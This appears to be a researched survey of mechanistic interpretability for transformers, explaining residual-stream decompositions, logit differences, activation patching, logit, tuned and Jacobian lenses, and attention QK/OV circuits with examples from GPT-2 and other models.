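# Analytic decompositions of transformer computation: what they predict about model behaviour and how the predictions are tested

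## What a transformer computes and what it means to explain it

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of words or other symbols into a prediction, usually of what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. People design the architecture, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does with an input. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure.

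An analytic decomposition rewrites a transformer's computation as a sum with one term for each part of the network, without changing the output. This is possible because much of the arithmetic inside a transformer consists of additions and matrix multiplications. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version on which most later work builds. Whether a decomposition also helps predict what a model will do depends on which claims follow from the algebra alone and which hold only for the weights learned in training.

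### From text to probabilities

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually predicts the correct name in such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model performs this task, which it calls indirect object identification because the correct name is that of the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small is a decoder-only transformer, which means that it predicts each piece of text from the text before it. It has only 12 layers, but larger models have much the same design.

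A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. A common word and the space before it usually form one token. The tokeniser splits rarer strings into more than one token. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, "Ralph" is one token after a space but two ("R" and "alph") without one. Wang and colleagues used only names that fit into a single token, so that one prediction gives the whole answer.

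The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small these vectors have 768 entries. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output.

Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by $W_K$ to get keys and by $W_V$ to get values. The dot product of the query with each key, scaled by a constant, gives one score per position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output at position $i$ is then a weighted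 average of the values, which a fourth matrix $W_O$ brings back to full length:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. In the example, the model predicts the next word from the final "to" position. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers that, at that position, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

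The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading in which the columns of the first matrix act as pattern detectors, and each detector that fires adds its own fixed vector to the output.

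The network normalises the vector before each attention layer and each MLP, and once more at the end. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned gains and offsets. Many newer models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The division makes it harder to express the result as a sum of separate contributions, because the divisor depends on every component that has added to the vector.

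At the end the network holds a normalised vector $z$ at the position of "to". The unembedding matrix contains one vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the dot product $z \cdot u_t$ is that token's logit, its score as the next token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z \cdot u_t}}{\sum_s e^{z \cdot u_s}}$$

### Why researchers explain the logit difference

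The obvious thing to explain would be the probability of "Mary". It is an awkward target, because the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and so the probability of one token depends on the logits of all the others. Taking logarithms gives $\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$, where $C$ is the logarithm of that sum. $C$ is the same for every token, so it cancels in a comparison of two:

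$$\log P(\text{Mary}) - \log P(\text{John}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

The right-hand side is the logit difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that this difference is exactly linear in $z$, whereas the log-probability of a single token is a nonlinear function of $z$. A decomposition needs this linearity so that, when $z$ is a sum of pieces, the logit difference is the sum of their separate contributions.

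The logit difference is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

The linearity holds only after normalisation. A component that changes the vector before that step both pushes it in some direction and changes the divisor, which rescales what the other components wrote. Chlenski and colleagues separate these two effects algebraically. The rescaling can change the logit difference even when the component's own push along $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ is zero.

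Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for preferring the logit difference. First, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, but its effect on the logit difference is the same. Second, the difference excludes anything that raises both names equally, such as a component that favours names in general. However, because it compares only two tokens, it doesn't measure how either name ranks against the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but the average probability it gave the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same kind of prompt. Some of the gap from 99.3% probably comes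 from sentences where a third token has a higher logit than both names.

Heimersheim and Nanda also note that a logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that damages a model can look like an improvement if the model had favoured the wrong answer. The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that one token position in a test of factual recall appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) argues for reporting probabilities alongside logits, partly because logit scales differ between models. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

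### Ablation and activation patching

A sum shows how a number came about. To find out whether a part matters, researchers interfere with the computation and see what changes.

Ablation means replacing the output of a component, such as an attention head, with a reference value and running the rest of the network as usual. The reference value may be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt, and the choice can change the result considerably. If the logit difference drops, the model used something in the original output that the reference value lacks.

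Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. For the example above, the second prompt might end with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal activation (any intermediate vector), copies it into a run on the other prompt, and measures how far this moves the logit difference from one answer towards the other.

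Copying an activation from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can disagree. When either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, yet restoring one brings the behaviour back. The choice of prompts also limits what a test can find. Exchanging the two names reveals components that track who receives the drink, but misses any component whose output is the same in both prompts, even if the model relies on it heavily.

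### Identities, approximations and hypotheses

Papers on transformers mix statements that evidence bears on in very different ways. An identity, such as the equation for the logit difference, is a rewriting that holds for any weights, including random ones. No measurement on a model can refute it, so if the two sides differ, the cause is a coding error or rounding. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use an identity to check their measurements. They add up the contributions of all components to a model's answer and compare the total with the model's actual output. The average mismatch was under 0.05 nats in both models they checked, which is good evidence that they recorded the components correctly but not evidence about how the models work.

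Identities can be hard to recognise. Gao and Gao gave models lists of example sentences with invented labels, "foo" and "bar", and then swapped the labels throughout. Copying the keys and values at the label positions from the swapped prompt, in every layer, moved one model's answer by 7.18 nats, exactly the full effect of the swap. This result was guaranteed because the two prompts were otherwise the same. Once those keys and values match, every other position has to compute what it would have computed in the swapped prompt. Gao and Gao prove this by induction over the layers, for any transformer, and credit a reviewer with pointing it out. The result therefore doesn't show that the model stores the labels at those positions. Copying the keys and values in only some of the layers was informative, because the outcome of that experiment was not guaranteed.

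An approximation replaces part of the computation with something simpler and is accurate only under some conditions. Freezing attention is the standard example. Elhage and colleagues describe it as running the model twice, recording every head's attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. In a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. The frozen model matches the real one exactly on the prompt that supplied the weights, but it may not match on other prompts, where the real heads may attend to different positions.

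Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also freeze the normalisation divisors. They liken the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Their model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group" correctly, but in the frozen version the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which their method leaves out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own use of the technique. To measure the effect of such omissions, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the real model and compared its responses with those that the frozen version implied. They found general qualitative agreement, with some deviations. Freezing the divisors seems a milder simplification than freezing attention, at least in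 the example that Chlenski and colleagues plot, where deleting part of a prompt had only a small rescaling effect.

An empirical hypothesis is a claim about the weights of a particular trained model. The architecture does not guarantee it, so it can be false. Wang and colleagues proposed that the three late heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. To test the copying part, they took the vector at a name's position early in the network, computed what each head would write if it attended only there, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

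An identity is compatible with every possible behaviour of a model, so it predicts none of them. Any predictive value must come from the approximations and hypotheses that people attach to the decomposition. The identity is still useful because it isolates the quantities that a hypothesis is about. The copying test above, for example, relies on a product of matrices that few people would think to compute without the decomposition. Sometimes a single formula is both an identity and the basis of an empirical hypothesis. Gao and Gao derive an expression for how much a head attends to matching examples in a prompt, and remark that "as algebra the proposition is trivial". The empirical claim is that constants fitted to a head on one set of prompts also describe it on different prompts. This held for some changes to the prompts but not for others.

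Two papers from 2026 argue for stricter standards in explaining models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* takes up Leavitt and Morcos's criticism that attention heatmaps and similar pictures often build intuition without offering a falsifiable claim. *Position* proposes that any paper making a causal claim about a model's mechanism should list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. It criticizes Wang and colleagues' paper for not stating such assumptions, though that paper tested its claims more thoroughly than most.

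### What an explanation can predict

The most common prediction is that ablating a component removes only its own contribution, so ablating a head that contributes 1 nat to the logit difference should lower the difference by 1 nat. This is easy to check and often wrong, because ablating the head also changes the outputs of other components.

A second type of prediction concerns odd behaviour on unusual inputs. Elhage and colleagues noticed that an attention head computes where to attend separately from what to write. So a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. In the weights of small models, they found many such errors, which someone studying only the outputs would have had little reason to look for.

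Predictions about new prompts are harder. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results give no evidence about prompts outside the distribution that produced them. A held-out prediction, one about prompts or settings not used to build the explanation, is therefore a much stronger test than a good fit to the original examples.

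Predictions about other models matter because outsiders cannot inspect the internals of many widely used systems and have to study open models instead. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions. For the median pair, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variance in the other's. When they deleted sentences from the prompts and compared how the models' answers shifted, the figure fell to 45%, so two models can agree on an answer while depending on different parts of the text.

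## The residual stream as a running sum

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector at a given position after $L$ layers is

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$. The attention output is the sum of the heads' outputs. Apart from some constant offsets, the final vector in GPT-2 small is therefore a sum of 157 terms: the starting vector and the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

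The equation is an identity, but it doesn't make the model linear, because each layer computes its term as a nonlinear function of the earlier terms.

### What follows from the algebra

A layer starts by multiplying the stream by an input matrix $W_{in}$. Since the stream is a sum, this is the same as multiplying each earlier term by $W_{in}$ and adding the results. If an earlier MLP layer has neuron activations $y$ and output matrix $W_{out}$, it contributes $y\,W_{out}W_{in}$ to the later layer's input. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{out}W_{in}$ "virtual weights", because it connects the two layers as if they were adjacent. In GPT-2 small, the virtual weights between two MLP layers form a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix with one entry for each pair of neurons. An attention head has three input matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$), so it has three sets of virtual weights with every earlier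 layer.

Virtual weights are exact except for the changing divisor in normalisation. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted part of a prompt, the change in the final normalisation's divisor had 6.0–16.2% as much effect on the logit difference as the change in the vector itself. Virtual weights also describe only potential connections, so a large entry has no effect on a prompt where the earlier neuron is inactive.

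The same products show that the individual entries of the stream need not mean anything. Take any rotation matrix $R$, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by $R^{-1}$. The virtual weights become $W_{out}RR^{-1}W_{in}$, and $R$ cancels. The model behaves exactly as before, although all its stream vectors have different entries. (LayerNorm's gains and mean subtraction do act on single entries, but one can fold them into the neighbouring matrices first.)

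Training may still treat some entries of the stream differently from others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found two outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B, an open language model, that appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream's variance from there on. The architecture allows the stream to be rotated, but this doesn't guarantee that a trained model spreads information evenly.

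Linearity also allows layers to pass separate information through the stream. If one component writes only along certain directions and another reads only along directions perpendicular to them, the second receives nothing from the first. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces. But the 12 heads of a single layer are enough to fill all 768 dimensions, so the heads across all layers cannot each have their own subspace. How far trained models separate this information has to be measured.

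### More neurons than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues argue that space in the stream must be scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the last 25. Everything the earlier neurons pass to the later ones at a given token position has to go through the stream. They expect the model to use superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

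The claim that space in the residual stream is scarce is a conjecture, although the neuron counts behind it are simple arithmetic. Many neurons may be inactive on any one prompt, and others may carry much the same information, so the amount of information need not grow with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also found that embeddings and unembeddings in large models mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves more room for other information.

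If space is scarce, removing information that later layers don't use might help a model. A later component can delete a term from the sum only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they would subtract the pattern that activates them. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and have output matrices that roughly negate what they read. Elhage and colleagues add that such components may delete information only in some contexts. The weights show that these components could erase information, but confirming that they do requires measurements on a running model.

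### The logit lens

Since the stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, one can stop the sum early and decode the result. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020. The user runs the model on a prompt and saves the stream at one position after layer $\ell$. The lens then applies the model's own final normalisation and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a logit for every token:

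$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\,W_U$$

Decoding the residual stream at layer $\ell$ as if it were the final state is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. The calculation is exact, but the idea that its result is the model's provisional answer at layer $\ell$ is a hypothesis, because training only requires the final state to be decodable in this way.

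If the hypothesis is right, the lens should show at which layer an answer forms. In GPT-2, the readings converge fairly steadily on the final output. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example from the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered a question with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." By layer 12, the lens probability of "capital" had risen by 0.96 from its baseline. The tokeniser splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". Most of the probability of "H" appeared at layer 15, and most of the probability of "anoi" appeared at layer 16. This fits the idea that the wording of the sentence is settled earlier than the fact.

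The readings don't always rise, however. The probability of "capital" fell by 0.08 at layer 14 and recovered at layer 15. Nguyen credits each layer with the change in the lens reading since the previous chosen layer, so the credits add up by construction to the total change in probability. A large credit doesn't show that the layer produced the answer, because the lens doesn't measure what the layer contributes through later layers. Nguyen proposes testing this by ablating the layers where answers appear.

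The lens fails much more badly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample text. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. They also measured the lens's bias by comparing its average probabilities over many texts with the model's average final output. The two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

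Belrose and colleagues suggest two reasons. The later layers' outputs may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out gives the unembedding an unusual input. The model may also represent the same feature in different directions at different layers. They found that the statistical structure of the stream changes gradually with depth, and often sharply at the final layer.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adds a learned correction for each layer:

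$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)}A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average output of the missing layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ maps the directions used at layer $\ell$ to those used at the end. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity and adjusts both so that the lens's output distribution matches the model's final one as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the target is the model's prediction, not the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

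The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, and removed the same directions from the running model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text and compared the resulting shifts in the lens output and the model's output. The shifts were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

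"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests the lens as a measure of when an answer forms. For each multiple-choice question, it compares the layer after which the top answer stopped changing with how late in training the model settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. It was higher than with the logit lens on eight tasks, and the logit lens gave a negative correlation on two tasks.

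A lens that predicts the output well may still misrepresent the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one prompt, the step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all. In the first third of the network, almost all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. The tuned lens's early readings can therefore look more sensible than the logit lens's without containing more information about the prompt.

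Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final stream at the same and later positions, and averages these matrices of derivatives (Jacobians) over a thousand texts. The average matrix replaces the tuned lens's $A_\ell$, and no constant is added. On the same prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". It was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's output. On multi-step questions, however, removing its direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Some advantage was to be expected, since the Jacobian lens averages causal effects.

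All three lenses approximate the later layers with a linear map. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the tuned lens therefore gives a low score to a head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it.

### Whether the model uses what a lens shows

Some recent experiments support lens readings. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens to describe two phases, in which a model first gathers the valid answer options and then chooses among them. The paper also tests this account without the lens, by copying activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question in Pythia 6.9B. When the activations were copied in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the multiple-choice options, as the two-phase account predicts. But the same result would occur if the early layers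 held little information about either task at the position where the activations were copied.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts whose example labels lead Llama-3.2-1B away from the right answer. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time on both these prompts and control prompts. By layer 14, it did so 0% of the time on the misleading prompts and 49% on the controls. Activation patching also had its largest effect at layer 14, which suggests that something there overrides the right answer. But the two methods agree only loosely, since patching layer 14 alone recovered 6.7% of the gap, and layers 7, 9 and 10 were also among the five most important.

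A more direct test is to edit the word that the lens shows. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) did this in *MicroLens* on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" that the model answered correctly. At the city name, the state was typically among the Jacobian lens's top five words from layer 7, but it was among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. When they replaced the "Texas" direction with the "California" direction at "Dallas" in layer 21, the model answered "Sacramento". Such swaps produced the new capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US cities, and in 98% of pairs in a version with countries. With the logit lens's directions, the success rates were 38% and 25%.

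The state also becomes readable at the last word of the prompt, from about layer 23. Swapping it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of country pairs. On the Dallas question, the model output "California" instead. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city name, and that the state at the last word is readable but unused. The successful swaps are stronger evidence than the failed ones, because a failed swap might only mean that later layers read the state from a direction that the lens missed.

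The best direction for an edit also depends on its purpose. In a separate test on capitals, Zahedi and colleagues tried to make the model name a different city by adding that city's direction at the last token. The logit lens direction worked for at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 onward, and the Jacobian lens direction only from layer 28. The running sum explains the first result because a vector that already points towards a word's unembedding can pass through the remaining layers by addition. The added vector was as long as the stream vector, so the test doesn't show that the model normally writes its answers this early.

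Zahedi and colleagues also tested whether a model's final answer can be read before the model writes out its reasoning. The Jacobian lens ranked that answer first at some position in the prompt for 92% of correctly answered factual questions and 43% of two-step ones, but for only 5% of ordering puzzles. They made no edits in this experiment, so the written reasoning may still have determined the answers.

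Researchers have found similar gaps using probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in the stream. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B hold conversations with partners of four levels of expertise. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% by chance. But when they added the difference between two levels to the stream at layer 8, the reading of a probe at the end of the network moved by only 1% of the full difference. An edit at layer 36 moved it by 86%. The final probe is a weak measure, because expertise was barely detectable in the later layers, but the model's output showed the same pattern. Late edits replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while edits at layer 8 replaced almost none. Perhaps the position that Okamoto and Sarti edited collects the relevant information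 from earlier words only after layer 8, which would explain why early edits there had little effect.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the positions that contain objects changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those positions, but patching them had no effect.

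## Attention heads split into where they look and what they write

Elhage and colleagues noticed that an attention head computes where to attend separately from what to write. Rewriting the attention layer in matrix form shows why.

The derivation starts with the layer as a whole. The original description of the transformer joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one for each head, turns the product into a sum:

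$$[r^1, r^2, \dots]\begin{bmatrix}W_O^1\\W_O^2\\\vdots\end{bmatrix} = \sum_h r^h W_O^h$$

Here $r^h$ is head $h$'s weighted average of the values. Heads in the same layer therefore don't affect one another, and each adds its own result to the residual stream.

Next, stack the stream vectors of all positions as the rows of a matrix $X$. Put the attention weights into a matrix $A$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to itself and to earlier positions. The output of one head is then

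$$\text{head}(X) = A\,X\,W_V W_O, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the head's queries and keys, and softmax acts on each row separately. $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left and mixes positions. The product $W_V W_O$ multiplies from the right and transforms the vector at every position in the same way. Elhage and colleagues write the head as $A \otimes W_O W_V$, with $A = \text{softmax}(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x)$. Their matrices come in the reverse order because they treat vectors as columns, and they leave out the constant scaling.

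A head's four weight matrices affect the model's output only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, determines what it writes from the positions it attends to. A query or key has no fixed meaning on its own, because multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the transpose of $M^{-1}$ changes every query and key but does not change the model's behaviour.

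All of this is algebra, so it holds for random weights too. With $A$ held fixed, as in a model with frozen attention, a head's output is linear in $X$. The head is nonlinear because $A$ itself depends on $X$, through an exponential and a division by the total over all visible positions.

### Multiplying out a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues apply the split to a model with an embedding, one attention layer and an unembedding, but no MLPs, normalisation or biases. Let $T$ be a matrix with one row per position, which has a 1 in the column of the token at that position and 0 elsewhere. If one ignores the position vectors, the starting stream is $T W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The logits are

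$$\Big(T W_E + \sum_h A^h T W_E W_{OV}^h\Big) W_U = T\,W_E W_U + \sum_h A^h\, T\, \big(W_E W_{OV}^h W_U\big)$$

This is the simplest case of path expansion. Each term on the right corresponds to one path from the input tokens to the logits, and the model's output is the sum of these terms.

The first term, the direct path, skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent only bigram statistics (how often one token follows another). A model with no attention layer would do best by making $W_E W_U$ approximate the logarithms of those frequencies. In a model with heads, the direct path represents the bigram statistics that the heads don't. Elhage and colleagues found that it often helps with pairs that don't follow from a general grammatical rule, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

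Each head has two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table $W_E W_{QK} W_E^{\top}$ gives the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens, and $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ gives the amount that each attended token adds to each logit. Together they describe "skip-trigrams", which are patterns of three tokens: a source token somewhere earlier, the current (destination) token, and a possible next token whose logit the head changes.

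To read skip-trigrams off the weights, one picks a source token and looks up which destination tokens give it high scores and which next tokens it promotes. In one head, "Israel … K" raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Most heads in the one-layer models largely copy. They raise the logit of the token they attend to, and attend to it mainly from tokens it could plausibly follow. Some heads copy words that the tokeniser has split. From "R", such a head attends back to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph". A few heads attend mainly by position, for example to the current or the previous token. The tables above don't show this because they omit the position vectors, which add further terms to the scores.

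With a vocabulary of 50,000, one table has 2.5 billion entries, but they are far from independent. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) notes that the rank of each table is at most the head's inner dimension, so for a head with 64 dimensions, about 6.4 million numbers determine the whole table.

### Errors that follow from the split

The attention weight depends on the source and destination tokens, while the OV table depends on the source and next tokens. No part of a single head depends on all three tokens, which causes the "keep in bay" error. Suppose a head attends to "keep" with weight $\alpha_{in}$ from "in" and $\alpha_{at}$ from "at", and its OV table has the entries $v_{mind}$ and $v_{bay}$ for "keep". After "in", the head adds $\alpha_{in}v_{mind}$ to the logit of "mind" and $\alpha_{in}v_{bay}$ to the logit of "bay". After "at", it adds $\alpha_{at}v_{mind}$ and $\alpha_{at}v_{bay}$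 to the same logits. Softmax weights are positive, so if the head promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", both entries must be positive. The head then also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

Elhage and colleagues chose their published examples of such errors partly because they were interesting. They did not measure how much the errors worsened the models' predictions, or whether larger models make them too. An error in one head need not affect the output, because the direct path or another head can offset it.

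Anthropic, the AI company where Elhage and colleagues did this work, later examined how several heads deal with the problem. Its *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. Many shared a source token but needed different next tokens for different destinations. When these skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads, so the tables of any one head were misleading.

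Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explains how two heads can represent many such skip-trigrams without error. Suppose "4" should follow "0 … 1", and "5" should follow "0 … 2". The first head always attends to the current token and promotes "4" after "1" and "5" after "2", whether or not "0" is present. The second head attends to "0" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the negative of the first head's output, so the two cancel. Trained models mixed the two roles, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams.

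The error therefore comes from a limit on single heads that a model can overcome. The solution also depends on the presence of "0" to stop the second head from attending to the current token, and neither of that head's tables has an entry for this effect.

### Eigenvalues as a sign of copying

Because the tables are too large to read in full, Elhage and colleagues looked for a number that would show whether a head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. If the OV table has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. The combination might be all plural words, or one word with different capitalisations. Often it contrasts two groups, such as male and female words, and each group raises its own logits and lowers the other's.

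A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. If a head copies, positive eigenvalues should dominate. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables directly. The result reflects training, since nothing in the architecture favours positive eigenvalues.

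The measure can still mislead. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\-2 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

in which each row gives the effect of one attended token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but the second token lowers its own logit by 1. Such cases arise because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular to each other. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the effects of tokens on their own logits. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying only on average.

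Elhage and colleagues tried other measures of copying, such as the diagonal entries themselves and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These also pointed to copying, but none seemed to them a fully reliable definition. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that help the model choose pronouns by copying a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens. The eigenvalues also don't depend on the QK circuit, so they can't show when a head would copy.

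### A task that no sum of skip-trigrams can solve

Elhage and colleagues said they understood one-layer models in the way one can understand a giant linear regression or a large database. They understood the algorithm, but the tables contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind. They also noted that individual entries can be hard to interpret. A head may have a zero entry for a useful pattern because another head already covers it. Scores in the QK table aren't comparable between destination tokens, because adding the same number to all of one token's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged.

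Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Wang and Variengien on indirect object identification, objected that even this claims too much. Elhage and colleagues had described one-layer models as an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram models. Shlegeris and some other readers took this to mean that one can rewrite the attention layer as a set of skip-trigrams. He showed that this is impossible, using a language with only four strings:

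- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The task is to predict the last character from the first three. Knowing only the first character, or only the second, leaves the odds at 50–50.

Suppose that each earlier character separately adds some amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. Call these amounts $s(A)$, $s(B)$, $s(C)$ and $s(D)$, and let $b$ be the contribution of Q, which is always the current token. Getting all four strings right requires

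$$\begin{aligned} s(A)+s(C)+b &> 0 \\ s(B)+s(D)+b &> 0 \\ s(A)+s(D)+b &< 0 \\ s(B)+s(C)+b &< 0 \end{aligned}$$

Adding the first two lines gives $s(A)+s(B)+s(C)+s(D)+2b > 0$, but adding the last two makes the same sum negative, so no choice of amounts can satisfy both. Letting the amounts depend on position doesn't help, because each letter always appears in the same position.

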